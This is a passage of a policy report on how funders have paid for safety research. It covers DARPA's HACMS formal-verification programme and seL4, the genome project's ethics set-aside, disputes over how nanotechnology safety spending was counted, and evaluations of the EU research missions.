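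The before-and-after comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the new version rejected any message that did not come from an authorised operator. A competent team could have added that check by ordinary methods. DARPA had no control group with the same budget and no proofs, so nobody knows how well such a team would have done. The camera test is stronger evidence for the proofs, because the attackers started inside the computer and had to get past seL4 to reach the flight controls.

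The engineers did not verify everything either. The Little Bird's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because the engineers expected the verified computer in front of it to keep attackers out. Klein and colleagues say that the argument from the proved components to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. The red team's final report praised the vehicles for resisting "most forms of attack", which is a strong result but weaker than later marketing claimed. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment, but that guarantee holds only if the hardware and the proof's other assumptions are sound.

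### What DARPA's money added

Research bodies in Australia and France produced seL4 and CompCert before DARPA funded HACMS, so DARPA did not pay for the hardest scientific step. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme in turn, write that the existence of the two was crucial to the decision to fund it.

The programme paid to put this work into real vehicles. The air team received $18 million over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the seL4 group's own account. Researchers tried each method on the quadcopter, whose software anyone could inspect, and Boeing then applied it to the helicopter, whose software was proprietary. Boeing's engineers did most of that work, which is good evidence that people without a doctorate in formal methods can use the results. They moved the old software into a compartment on top of seL4, split it into several compartments,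 and then rewrote the most sensitive parts. Engineers can follow the same steps to protect other existing systems without starting again.

The seL4 group released the kernel as open source in July 2014, two years into HACMS, and Heiser and colleagues credit the release with bringing it into several security-critical products. The group might have released it without the programme. Heiser also credits HACMS, in his 2023 lecture slides *seL4 Deployments & seL4 Research at TS*, with repairing the reputation of formal methods after years of "over-promising and under-delivering" and with a "major re-think in US defence". He has an obvious interest in that judgment, but the Pentagon's later spending is consistent with it.

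Australia was less committed to the work. In May 2021 its national research agency decided to disband the team that had created seL4. Heiser (2021) attacked the decision in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*.

### Adoption up to 2026

In December 2023 DARPA's leaders gave HACMS their annual Game Changer award, which the seL4 Foundation (2023) describes as a prize for the most influential programme of the preceding ten years. There is less evidence that HACMS changed how people write software.

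DARPA's *HACMS* lists satellites and self-driving convoy trucks among the military systems on which the agency has applied the tools. By 2020, a communication device built on seL4 had been approved to handle defence information classified up to secret. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, has put seL4 in its ONVO L60. NIO also reports that more than 600,000 cars use some part of its operating system, but that total includes older models and is not a count of cars running seL4. The seL4 Foundation points out that many uses are not public, so any list is incomplete.

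Shull (2026) counts over 20 successful transfers of DARPA's formal-methods tools to military purchasing programmes in *Provable Security*, a set of Pentagon slides. The same slides describe software as critical to almost every weapons system, so that is a modest number for about a decade. A Senate committee seems to have agreed, because it directed the Pentagon to draw up a strategy for getting DARPA's formal-methods research into production. DARPA itself says that the military still needs to adopt the tools broadly. Most engineers have not yet built what HACMS showed was possible.

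Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security* reported at the time that HACMS originally aimed to produce public tools for both commercial and defence software. The code is public, but DARPA admits that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and take a long time to learn. Several later programmes address this, including PROVERS, which is developing tools that guide engineers without specialist training, and SafeDocs, which worked on parsers, the routines that read incoming files and messages. DARPA says parsers are involved in roughly 80 percent of the flaws in a standard public list.

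TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate the translation of old C code into Rust, because rewriting so much code by hand would be far too expensive. Much of the world's software is written in C, where a mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers exploit such mistakes. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. This guarantee is much weaker than seL4's, since a program that never misuses memory can still do the wrong thing, but the compiler checks it automatically, so nobody has to write a proof.

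DARPA has also funded efforts to find flaws in software instead of proving that it has none. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of those, and found 18 others that were not planted. This approach suits old code, because the owners only have to accept a repair. But a repaired program may still contain other flaws, and attackers can use similar systems to look for them.

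The Pentagon is now trying the HACMS approach on aircraft in service. Under the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, the Air Force will add the tools to its MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). A red team will then attack the result. The other services are due to follow with their own projects. DARPA plans to collect data on cost and time as well as security, so these projects should give better evidence than HACMS did on what a retrofit costs.

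### Why so little software has a proof

The usual explanation for the limited use of formal verification is cost. At seL4's rate, proving all of the Little Bird's original software, about 107,000 lines, would have taken nearly 120 person-years. Fisher and colleagues reply that engineers need to prove only the kernel and a few other critical parts, because the kernel can contain the rest. Klein and colleagues argue that such systems can now cost less than traditional testing. Shull's slides list the belief that formal methods are prohibitively expensive as a misconception, and cite a 2025 Pentagon assessment of one product that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. A single product is limited evidence, and most of the people making these arguments work on formal methods or fund them.

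Experts are also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software firm Kry10 calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted" and blames over-promising, tools that are painful to use, and researchers who prefer the laboratory to supporting customers.

Companies have adopted formal methods without a government programme where the methods saved them trouble. Facebook's INFER tool checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes. It proves only that certain common errors are absent, but programmers still find that useful. Amazon uses related methods to find rare design errors in its cloud services, which are so heavily used that one-in-a-million events happen every second. Full proofs protect buyers better, but the firm that writes the software has to pay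 for them, and it rarely pays for the damage when its software fails. Fisher and colleagues suggest that verification might become a very good investment in some industries if firms were liable for faulty code.

The Pentagon could supply this incentive as a buyer. The HACMS managers hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that firms would then use the same skills on products such as insulin pumps. Nine years later, Shull's slides still list the lack of clear guidance that rewards adoption as a main obstacle. Shull proposes a five-level scale, from an automatically extracted description of a system's structure up to full proofs of security.

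The Orange Book also ranked products by level, and most manufacturers stopped near the bottom. To reach the top level in the 1980s, a product needed elaborate security features as well as strong proof, which ruled out the simple products that would have been easiest to verify. The new levels avoid this fault because they mostly describe the evidence that a contractor must supply, so a simple product could reach the highest.

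### Whether AI changes the price

Many people in the field now expect AI to do most of the work of writing proofs. AI systems already write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. Software proofs suit them well because a separate program checks every step, so an engineer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. ARIA, the British agency, is funding verification tools partly because it expects this. If AI cut the labour a hundredfold, the 120 person-years for the Little Bird would fall to 1.2.

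Making proofs easier to produce would also address an old objection to verification. Peter Neumann, who worked on one of the first attempts to verify an operating system, argued that proving a whole system was unrealistic because the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished. An AI that repaired the proof after every change could keep up, so secure products would no longer reach the market already out of date.

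A computer can check that software follows its rules, but people still have to decide what those rules should be and whether they are wise. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can state concisely what it means for a kernel to be correct. The engineers on the HACMS air team decided that an authorised operator could give the aircraft any order, including one to crash, because they did not want to limit in advance what a legitimate military user might need to do.

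Easier proofs would not guarantee buyers for proven software either. "C2 by '92" succeeded because most manufacturers could meet the requirement with their standard products. If AI makes it that easy to prove memory safety, the Pentagon could require such proofs in its purchases and still have enough suppliers. In the slides, Shull promises a best-practices guide and asks firms for ideas, but does not yet propose such a requirement.

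## Safety shares inside larger programmes: the human genome and nanotechnology

DARPA funded secure software through a separate programme. A set-aside, which some people now propose for AI, instead gives safety a fixed share of the technology's budget. Safety funding then grows whenever that budget does, and nobody has to argue for it again each year.

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, set money aside in advance for ethical, legal and social questions. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated American research on extremely small materials and devices since 2001, reserved no money for safety, but its officials added up what each agency reported spending on safety.

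### Ethics in the genome budget

James Watson, the first head of the genome project at the NIH, pushed for ethics funding. Jean McEwen, who later directed the ethics programme, recalled in an article quoted by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) that it began "almost as an afterthought". According to an early NHGRI review, the institute committed 3 percent of its budget to ethics at first and 5 percent later. Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum in 1993. According to ELSIhub (2024), an online centre for this research, the ethics budget rose from $1.6 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, not adjusted for inflation.

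The money created an academic field in which lawyers, doctors, philosophers and anthropologists studied privacy, consent and genetic testing, many of them at 11 research centres the institute funded. Other countries set up similar programmes. The institute also funded a group of researchers who worked out how doctors should test people for inherited cancer risk and care for them afterwards. In a report published by NHGRI, the programme's evaluators judged that without the funding this guidance would "almost certainly" not have existed, or would have been less careful. Few programmes make such a direct claim about what would have happened without them. But the evaluators were judging their own programme, and doctors would have needed some guidance once cancer gene tests went on sale, so the money more likely improved the guidance than created it.

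Genetic discrimination is the best test of whether the ethics research changed the law. Many people feared that insurers and employers would use genetic tests against them, and in May 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which forbids health insurers and employers to do so. ELSIhub claims only that the programme's scholarship "contributed momentum", which seems about right. Members of Congress had proposed such laws since 1995, patient groups wanted one, and the House passed the Act by 414 votes to 1. With that much support, Congress would probably have acted without the research.

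The programme has a stronger claim to have influenced state law, and many states legislated before Congress did. The Department of Energy, which funded the genome project and its ethics research, also paid for a model law called the Genetic Privacy Act. The evaluators credited the model law with a direct effect on state legislation. Lawmakers who already want a law can easily borrow from a finished draft.

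The Act probably did more to speed up genetics than to steer it. Its supporters argued that fear of discrimination was keeping people from taking tests and joining research studies. The ethics research affected how scientists work, because the NIH used it in writing its rules on sharing genomic data, but it seems to have had little influence on what they studied. An advisory panel told NHGRI that the ethics portfolio was "only partially related" to the needs of the institute's other projects.

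The panel approved of that distance because it wanted ethics researchers to raise questions that genome scientists were not yet asking. Critics doubted that a programme funded from the genome budget could serve the public's interests when they differed from those of the genome scientists. Both concerns are reasonable. Ethics researchers who work apart from the scientists can criticise them more freely, but are also easier to ignore.

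### Nanotechnology's share by year

Nanotechnology works at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unfamiliar ways. The physicist Andrew Maynard explained the safety problem to a House committee by comparing a knife with a skillet, which are both mostly iron but are dangerous in different ways because of their shapes. Nanomaterials also differ by shape, but the differences are visible only under a powerful microscope. Some carbon nanotubes, which are strong, light cylinders used in touchscreens and baseball bats, have harmed the lungs of rats. Silver particles that keep socks from smelling can wash out and may kill useful bacteria at sewage works.

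The first five rows below come from GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) and the rest from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Category | Spending | Share of the initiative's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Environmental, health and safety research | $43 million | 3% |
| 2007 | Same | $54 million | 3% |
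| 2008 | Same | $72 million | 4% |
| 2009 | Same | $77 million | 4% |
| 2010 | Same | $90 million | 5% |
| 2024 | "Responsible development", which includes ethics | $54 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Same | $49 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | Same | $16 million | 1.1% |

Amounts up to 2010 are in 2010 dollars, and later ones are not adjusted for inflation. The later category covers more than safety research, so safety research alone received at most 2.4 percent in 2024, about half its 2010 share. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the whole initiative by 32 percent and responsible development by 68 percent. It requested no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies hazards to workers.

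The National Research Council, which reviews the initiative for Congress, thought even the earlier spending was too low. FDAnews' *Nanotechnology Risk Research Underfunded in U.S., Report Says* quotes its 2006 conclusion that agencies "need to support far more" research on risks. In 2009 a Council panel found that the government's safety strategy lacked clear goals and a plan to reach them, and in 2012 the Council published its own strategy. The latest review, from 2025, focused on laboratories and equipment, and none of its six recommendations was about safety research.

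### The recount

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, set up in 2005 by the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, doubted the official totals. Its first estimate, given in a 2006 report on the Pew website, was that agencies had spent only $11 million on "highly relevant" risk research in 2005, about 1 percent of the initiative's budget.

The Project got more information in February 2008, when the government published its safety strategy. The strategy listed 246 projects worth $68 million in 2006 but did not give their individual budgets. Staff at the Project read each project's published summary, graded it as highly relevant to nanotechnology's risks, substantially relevant, somewhat relevant or marginal, and then looked up the budgets in public sources. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech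 Risk Research* reported that 62 projects were highly relevant and that they cost about $13 million.

For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), several auditors separately read the summaries or grant applications of 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research. They discussed doubtful cases with the agencies and sometimes changed their minds. They concluded that 22 of the projects, worth $6.5 million, were not mainly about risk.

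*The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008) gives the Project's figures under looser definitions and for a longer list of projects, including some the government had missed. Maynard was the Project's chief science adviser. The table compares the counts for 2006, assuming a total budget of $1.35 billion.

| Who counted | What counted as safety research | Total | Share |
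|---|---|---|---|
| Government, in its strategy | Any relevance to safety | $68.0 million | 5.0% |
| Government, in its budget report | Safety as the primary purpose | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
| GAO, at five agencies | Same test, applied to each project | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Project, using the government's list | High or substantial relevance | $28.9 million | 2.1% |
| Project, using the government's list | High relevance only | $12.8 million | 0.9% |
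| Project, using its longer list | High or substantial relevance | $37.8 million | 2.8% |
| Project, using its longer list | High relevance only | $20.4 million | 1.5% |

Maynard called the $68 million figure "highly misleading". That was partly unfair, because the government had asked agencies for a broad list, and Maynard accepted that all 246 projects had some relevance. But Maynard was right to object that the government had published a total without grading the projects or giving their budgets.

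The counts are closer than the Project's announcement suggested. The Project's total is close to GAO's when it includes "substantially relevant" projects, and its longer list almost equals the official figure, although the projects differ. Most of the disagreement is about basic science, such as how particles enter cells. Maynard wanted research that answered immediate questions about what makes a material harmful, how to use it safely and what happens after people throw it away. The strict count is the right one for a regulator who needs those answers soon, but the looser one is fairer to a funder trying to build up a new field.

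The grades also depended on who assigned them. *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short (2008)*, the Project's first response to the strategy, put 40 percent of the listed projects, about 98, in the "highly relevant" group. Two months later the Project counted 62 in that group.

### The government's answer

Officials replied that nobody could separate safety research exactly from other nanotechnology research. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, wrote to GAO that the figures were "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that more detailed guidance would not improve coordination. Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* reports similar testimony from Floyd Kvamme, another presidential adviser, who said it was not feasible to label projects as exclusively safety research. Kvamme expected the safety share to keep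 rising as industry took over more of the work on applications. The share rose until 2010, but by 2024 it was lower than when he spoke.

A draft House bill would have required agencies to spend at least 10 percent of the nanotechnology budget, about $150 million a year, on safety research. The White House opposed setting an "arbitrary" share. Russell (2008), a White House science official, argued in *Statement of Ambassador Richard M. Russell* that agencies should first identify the most important gaps and then fund research to fill them. He pointed out that spending with safety as its primary purpose had more than doubled, from $35 million in 2005 to $76 million in the 2009 request. Congress never enacted the 10 percent minimum.

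GAO's findings support part of the government's defence. Most of the 22 doubtful projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Many began while the initiative had a category for environmental improvement, which officials abolished in 2005. Agencies then moved the projects into the safety category because no other category fitted. This relabelled the projects without changing the work, but the agencies need not have intended to deceive anyone.

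The official totals undercounted safety research as well as overcounting it. They left out 15 safety projects that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out between 2004 and 2007, and the NIH did not count drug research that also showed how toxic the particles were.

When GAO repeated the audit for 2010, it had doubts about 43 of 236 projects, the same 18 percent as before. Because the share had not changed, the error exaggerated the amount of safety research but not its growth. Without the doubtful projects, the total rose from $30.5 million to $76 million. The total still roughly doubled after subtracting temporary stimulus money and agencies that GAO had not audited the first time.

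### How to detect relabelling

The cheapest precaution is to publish the title, summary and budget of every project, so that outsiders can repeat the count. Maynard overstated the case when he told Congress that any assessment without such data was "worthless", but the Project needed months of work to find budgets that the government could have published with each title.

A funder also has to define what counts as safety research before agencies report their projects. GAO recommended better guidance in 2008, but the government had issued none by February 2012. Agencies still had to decide for themselves whether a study of a nanotechnology drug's effectiveness was "primarily" about safety. The National Science Foundation was reporting any project with some relevance to safety, and GAO doubted that 20 of its 49 projects belonged in the count.

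Two teams of readers could grade the same projects independently, and the funder could publish a strict total and a loose one. Frequent disagreement between the teams would show that a small change in the share meant little. The readers should also search for safety work outside the official category, because checking only the projects inside it would reveal only the errors that inflate the total.

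Even a perfect count of subjects can't show whether the money changed anyone's work. To find out, an auditor could compare each project with the scientist's earlier proposals, much as Myers compared funding calls with scientists' past papers.

### What a share guarantees

A minimum share guarantees only that agencies will report spending that much. If the 10 percent rule had passed, agencies would have needed about $150 million for 2009, but they had requested $76 million. The strategy counted every project with any relevance to safety, which raised the 2006 total by 80 percent. Counting the same way for 2009 would have raised the $76 million to about $137 million, closing most of the gap without any new research.

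The genome programme was less exposed to relabelling because it reserved the money in advance and awarded it to ethics research. The nanotechnology initiative had no money of its own, so agencies chose their projects first and classified them afterwards. A dedicated fund makes relabelling harder, though not impossible.

Once in place, a fixed share keeps the ratio of safety research to other research constant. At 5 percent, the ratio is 5 to 95 whether the whole budget is $1 billion or $2 billion. This stops safety research from falling behind as a technology grows, but it also means that safety funding shrinks if the government loses interest in the technology, even while the products stay on sale.

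Reserving a share of a programme's budget for safety also does not settle who decides which risks to study. Environmental Defense (2007), an American campaign group, wanted a clearer separation between the officials who promote nanotechnology and those who examine its risks. It said it did not want safety researchers to work in isolation, and they would still need samples and advice from the people making the materials.

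### Whether products changed

In one case, the genome programme may have changed what companies sold. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent naturally occurring genes, which ended one company's hold on testing for the main breast cancer genes. Rival laboratories began offering tests almost at once. ELSIhub says that the programme's scholarship on patents informed the ruling. But the Justice Department had also argued against such patents, and the scientists and patients who brought the case had their own reasons, so the research was probably one influence among several.

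Safety research on nanotechnology seems to have affected how people handle materials more than which materials they make. NIOSH warned that inhaling nanoscale titanium dioxide might cause cancer, a concern for factory workers, while the FDA found that the same material in sunscreen was unlikely to penetrate the skin deeply. The FDA's finding helps keep a useful product on sale and, if correct, is as valuable as a warning.

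Regulators often lacked the power to act on what researchers found. In 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission could not require approval before a product went on sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency's reporting rules could miss materials made in small quantities. The initiative's strategies also had no performance targets, so officials could not show whether the research was meeting its goals. The audits counted projects and dollars, so they could not show whether any manufacturer had redesigned or withdrawn a product.

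The National Science and Technology Council now says that responsible development builds public confidence and "speeds laboratory discoveries to market". Some of the work in the responsible development category concerns tiny plastic particles, many of which come from the breakdown of ordinary plastic. NIOSH researchers identified such particles in human tissue by adapting methods they had developed for carbon nanotubes. The earlier safety research was therefore useful, but the hazard comes mostly from packaging, tyres and clothing, not from nanotechnology.

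## Official evaluations of the EU missions

The genome and nanotechnology programmes paid for safety research alongside work with another purpose, whereas protection is the purpose of the European Union's five missions. They are meant to reduce the harm from cancer, climate change, polluted seas and rivers, city emissions and degraded soil. Because each mission deals with a broad hazard to society rather than the faults of one technology, evaluators have struggled to decide what to measure, and most of their figures are counts of activity.

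### Five goals for 2030

The missions belong to Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. Expert boards proposed them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched them in September 2021. According to a Commission paper filed with the Council of the European Union, a mission sets a goal but leaves the means open, so it funds a portfolio of projects from different disciplines.

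In the first three years, the missions received 10 percent of the money for global challenges and industry, the largest part of Horizon Europe. If they kept that share, they had received about €2.5 billion by January 2025, or roughly €500 million each. This is little for the size of their goals, so the missions depend on national governments, regions and cities to take up the results and pay for most of the change.

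The table gives the missions' goals and progress towards them. The late-2024 figures come from the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025). The Commission announced the later figures with a new review in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU climate resilience targets surpassed as Horizon Missions eye 2030 ambitions* (2026).

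| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Late 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Improve the lives of more than 3 million people | No figure available | 2.3 million people expected to benefit by 2030 |
| Climate adaptation | Help at least 150 regions and communities become resilient | 145 regions receiving support | 292 authorities have taken adaptation measures |
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral cities | 53 cities with approved plans, none climate-neutral | 107 cities with signed contracts |
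| Oceans and waters | Restore seas, rivers and lakes | 225 demonstration sites | 349 demonstration sites |
| Soil | 100 "living labs" and model sites | 25 living labs | 45 living labs |

The soil mission aims to set up 100 living labs, which are working places, such as farms, where researchers and users test methods together. It could meet this goal even if Europe's soils got worse. The ocean mission has more demanding targets, such as halving plastic litter at sea, but the announced figures are for the number of places testing solutions, not the amount of litter.

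The Commission says the adaptation mission has already exceeded its target, counting 292 authorities that have taken some adaptation measure. The target, however, was for 150 places to become resilient. A town that plants trees in one schoolyard has taken a measure but may be just as vulnerable to floods. The city contracts are promises to cut emissions. The Commission projects a 76 percent cut by 2030, backed by more than €13 billion of investment, some of which is still being arranged.

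The cancer mission is the hardest to assess. In 2025 its staff were still working out what "improving lives" means for a disease that can return after treatment. The mission was supporting 20 clinical trials with over 3,000 patients, about a thousandth of its target. A roadshow about prevention in Lithuania, Poland and Romania had drawn 16,804 visitors. The figure of 2.3 million announced in 2026 is therefore a projection, and most of the people in it must be outside those trials. If it includes everyone offered a better screening test, for example, it will be far larger than the number of people whose cancer is found earlier.

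### Whether research changed direction

By January 2025, mission projects had produced 33 peer-reviewed papers, one patent or similar right, and 87 new products, processes and methods, according to the interim evaluation. Projects across Horizon Europe had reported 4,299 papers, so the missions accounted for less than 1 percent of the papers with roughly 6 percent of the money. This is weak evidence against the missions, since they started later than the rest of the programme and weren't set up to write papers. Only 6.6 percent of all Horizon Europe projects had finished.

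None of those counts is evidence that scientists or engineers turned to different subjects. The evaluation does give a small example of a mission changing what funders asked for. The cancer mission talked with more than 100 young survivors, who described problems that continue long after treatment. The Commission then added a €36 million call for research on the late effects of cancer treatment in teenagers and young adults. To show that the call steered research, an evaluator would still have to check whether the winners were already studying late effects, as Myers did for the NIH's targeted calls.

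The soil mission built a public dashboard that tracks soil health across the EU with 19 indicators, some of which cover the whole territory for the first time. The Commission also says the mission contributed to its proposal for a soil-monitoring law. A law requiring governments to monitor soil would probably outlast the mission's projects, but the evaluation does not describe how the proposal would have looked without the mission.

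The Commission also surveyed universities, companies, public bodies and citizens. Just over half thought that creating the missions had strengthened the impact of European research. But only 30 percent thought missions were more effective than ordinary collaborative research, and 20 percent were satisfied with the missions' progress, while 12 percent were dissatisfied. This support is lukewarm, even though many people who answer such surveys have received EU money or hope to, which gives them reason to be favourable.

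### How the reviews handled the counterfactual

The evaluators explained their points of comparison openly. Where they could, they compared Horizon Europe with its predecessor, Horizon 2020, at the same stage, or with targets in EU law. Otherwise, they presented the new figures without a baseline, as they did for nearly all the mission figures because the missions are new. They also used macroeconomic models to estimate how much the whole programme would add to GDP, but those estimates are not evidence that it steered technology.

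In its first review of the missions, two years after their launch, the Commission concluded that they were on track for 2030 in important areas, according to *Results of the First Review of EU Missions Published*, a notice from UKRO, the UK research councils' Brussels office. Yet in 2025 the Commission's evaluators wrote that nobody had finalised the framework for monitoring the missions, although the regulation that created them required indicators and milestones. Without agreed indicators, "on track" could mean little more than that projects had started.

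The European Commission's *Commission Expert Group to support the monitoring of EU Missions* (2024), by an independent group of experts, found that countries took up the missions faster and more fully where the goals closely matched policies they already had. Existing policies may provide the officials, budgets and laws that a mission needs. But similar work was also most likely to happen anyway in those countries, so the missions may have added least where they appear most successful.

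Suppose a city would have cut its emissions by 60 percent by 2030 under national law, and it pledges 76 percent in its contract. If it keeps the pledge, at most 16 percentage points of the cut are due to the mission. A review that attributes the full 76 to the mission overstates its effect almost fivefold.

The cities mission offers an unusually good chance to estimate that difference. Of the 377 cities that expressed interest, the Commission selected 100 in the EU and 12 in associated countries, and rejected 265. An evaluator could compare selected and rejected cities within the same country, where national climate law is the same. The comparison would be imperfect, because the Commission chose cities from all 27 member states and so probably did not go by quality alone, and because rejected cities may have copied their neighbours' plans. It would still be much better than no comparison,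 provided someone records the rejected cities' emissions before 2030.

Research projects could be evaluated the same way, because Horizon Europe rejects about seven in ten of the proposals that its reviewers rate as high quality. Economists have already used this method to evaluate the SME Instrument, an EU scheme for small firms, which shows that the method can be used on European grants.

### The auditors' opinion

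The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined the Commission's plans for the next research programme (2028–2034) in *Opinion 02/2026*. The opinion covers a draft law and does not assess the missions, but two of its criticisms apply to them.

Most of the indicators proposed for research measure outputs, such as the number of companies supported, and the auditors consider them insufficient for judging performance. The next programme could therefore end with the same kind of evidence as the current one. The auditors also noted that the text accompanying the draft requires a mid-term report and a final evaluation but the articles do not, and suggested adding the requirement to the articles.

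The auditors' other criticism concerns "EU added value", the idea that the Union should pay for what its members cannot achieve alone. No EU law defines the term, and the auditors recalled that the Commission had not yet assessed the added value of its 2021–2027 programmes. This test is stricter than asking whether private firms would have paid. If the German government would have funded a flood-warning project, an EU grant for it adds nothing at European level, even if no company would have funded it.

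The European Court of Auditors' *Europe’s Beating Cancer Plan* (2026) covers the EU's wider cancer policy, which the cancer mission supports with research. The auditors found that some of the initiatives the Commission funded duplicated others, and that the Commission tracked the plan's progress but had no framework for assessing the initiatives' impact. The mission shares this weakness. EU Reporter's *Europe’s Beating Cancer Plan* (2025), a news article on an earlier study of the plan, says consultants found that the plan was delivering in some areas but falling short on prevention. It also quotes a remark that officials had introduced indicators for the mission "but are not using them now".

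### Asking for responsible research

Under Horizon 2020, the Commission had tried to steer research by asking researchers in every subject to work more responsibly, rather than by choosing subjects. Under the label Responsible Research and Innovation, it wanted them to attend to ethics, gender equality, science education, open access to results and the views of the public. If this had worked, it would have been an attractive way to promote safety, because a funder could have influenced thousands of projects without setting up a new programme.

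*Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (Novitzky et al., Science, 2020) found that Horizon 2020 had not integrated ethics, public engagement and open access consistently, and concluded that the EU promoted responsible research in principle but implemented it poorly. The policy covered the whole programme, so there was no comparison group to show what researchers would have done without it. The finding is still discouraging, because adding a paragraph about ethics to a proposal takes almost no effort. If a funder cannot get even that consistently, it has little reason to expect changes in the laboratory.

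This is probably because applicants respond to whatever decides who wins. Reviewers judge Horizon proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of the plan, so an applicant with ten pages will use them on those criteria unless reviewers also mark the section on responsibility and someone later checks that the work was done. Where reviewers do mark that section, the danger is that applicants will relabel their work with words they have learned score well.

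Of the Horizon Europe projects that gave the information, 49 percent said they had involved citizens or users, and among mission projects the figure was 67 percent. In Horizon 2020, only 2.9 percent of projects had reported involving civil society by early 2017. Researchers may have changed how they work, but the question also changed, and projects answer it themselves. A single workshop and a trial designed jointly with patients could both count. The €36 million call that followed meetings with young cancer survivors is better evidence, because public involvement changed what the money was for.

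### Whether missions need a different test

The economist Mariana Mazzucato's 2018 report for the Commission, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, helped to shape the missions. Mazzucato argues that the state creates and shapes markets, and that its role should not be limited to correcting market failures, such as pollution that nobody pays for. The Apollo programme, for example, gave firms a reason to develop electronics and materials that later had many other uses. A narrow cost-benefit test compares small changes in an economy that otherwise stays the same, so it misses how a programme changes which industries exist and what firms expect.

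Karl Wennberg and Christian Sandström edited *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State* (2022), whose title is a reply to Mazzucato's best-known book. They and other critics argue that missions invite capture, in which the firms, agencies and universities that stand to gain help choose the goals and then receive the money. They also argue that officials cannot know in advance which solutions will work, and that advocates rely on a few famous successes and seldom ask what else the money could have funded. Landing on the moon, they add, was an engineering problem with one customer, whereas tackling cancer and climate change requires millions of people to change what they do.

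Some of the evidence on energy supports Mazzucato. A cost-benefit test of the German solar subsidy in 2000 could hardly have accounted for the Chinese factories that followed. The models of clean and dirty technology also have a tipping point, which evaluators will usually miss if they measure the effect of one more year of support. *Critical optimism*, by the consultancy Technopolis Group, makes a related case for the missions, arguing that changes in governance and behaviour matter for the green transition but are often harder to bring about than investment in technology.

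But in the same models, a subsidy that stops too early can look like a success on the day it ends, which is a reason not to rely on the theory alone. A theory that excuses a programme from early tests should include a later test that the programme could fail. The missions also lack much of what made solar power succeed, because they mostly fund research and demonstrations and buy little. In response to the 2023 review, the Commission promised more public procurement of new products, which suggests it saw the gap.

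The critics are largely right about the lack of evidence for the missions so far. After five years, nobody has published a comparison that shows how much the missions added. This doesn't show that they added nothing. Ordinary Horizon Europe research is in a similar position, since the work programmes for its main subject areas had no indicators or targets for judging progress either.

The case for capture is weaker. People consulted in 2023 called the missions' governance "cumbersome, complex and lacking transparency", and in 2025 the Commission had still not published lists of the soil mission's living labs or the regions in the adaptation mission. This secrecy makes capture harder to detect, but it is not evidence that it happened. The Commission could settle part of the question by publishing who took part, who proposed each topic and who won the resulting grants.

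Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of missions is about what makes a good one, but their standards are closer than they seem. Mazzucato's report recommended goals that are targeted, measurable and time-bound. The goal to "improve the lives of more than 3 million people" has a date and a number, but unlike with Apollo, nobody can tell whether it has been met until officials define an improved life. It therefore fails Mazzucato's standard as well as the critics'.

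### Plans after 2027

The missions' future was still under negotiation in late 2026. The Commission's July 2025 proposal for the next programme kept them and nearly doubled the programme's overall budget to €175 billion. The national governments agreed on most of their position on 26 June 2026, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). Their text, the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), would continue to fund mission research only up to 2030. Money to put the results into use would come from other EU sources, chiefly a new European Competitiveness Fund. Under the same text, the missions should also help create "lead markets", meaning early buyers for new products.

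Funding the missions through the Competitiveness Fund would bring them closer to what Mazzucato recommends and make them easier to judge. An evaluator could count how many cities outside the programme bought a heating system that a mission had tested, or how many hospitals adopted a new screening method. But the fund exists to strengthen European industry, so protective work that earns firms little, such as improving soil health, may struggle to get money from it.

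The European Parliament may want to give missions a larger role. According to Neth-ER, the Dutch research office in Brussels, a draft by the Parliament's lead negotiator would make missions and "moonshots", a new set of very ambitious projects, general instruments for several parts of the programme. *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, and asked for €200 billion. The full Parliament had yet to approve it, and talks with the governments could not start until they had agreed on the money.

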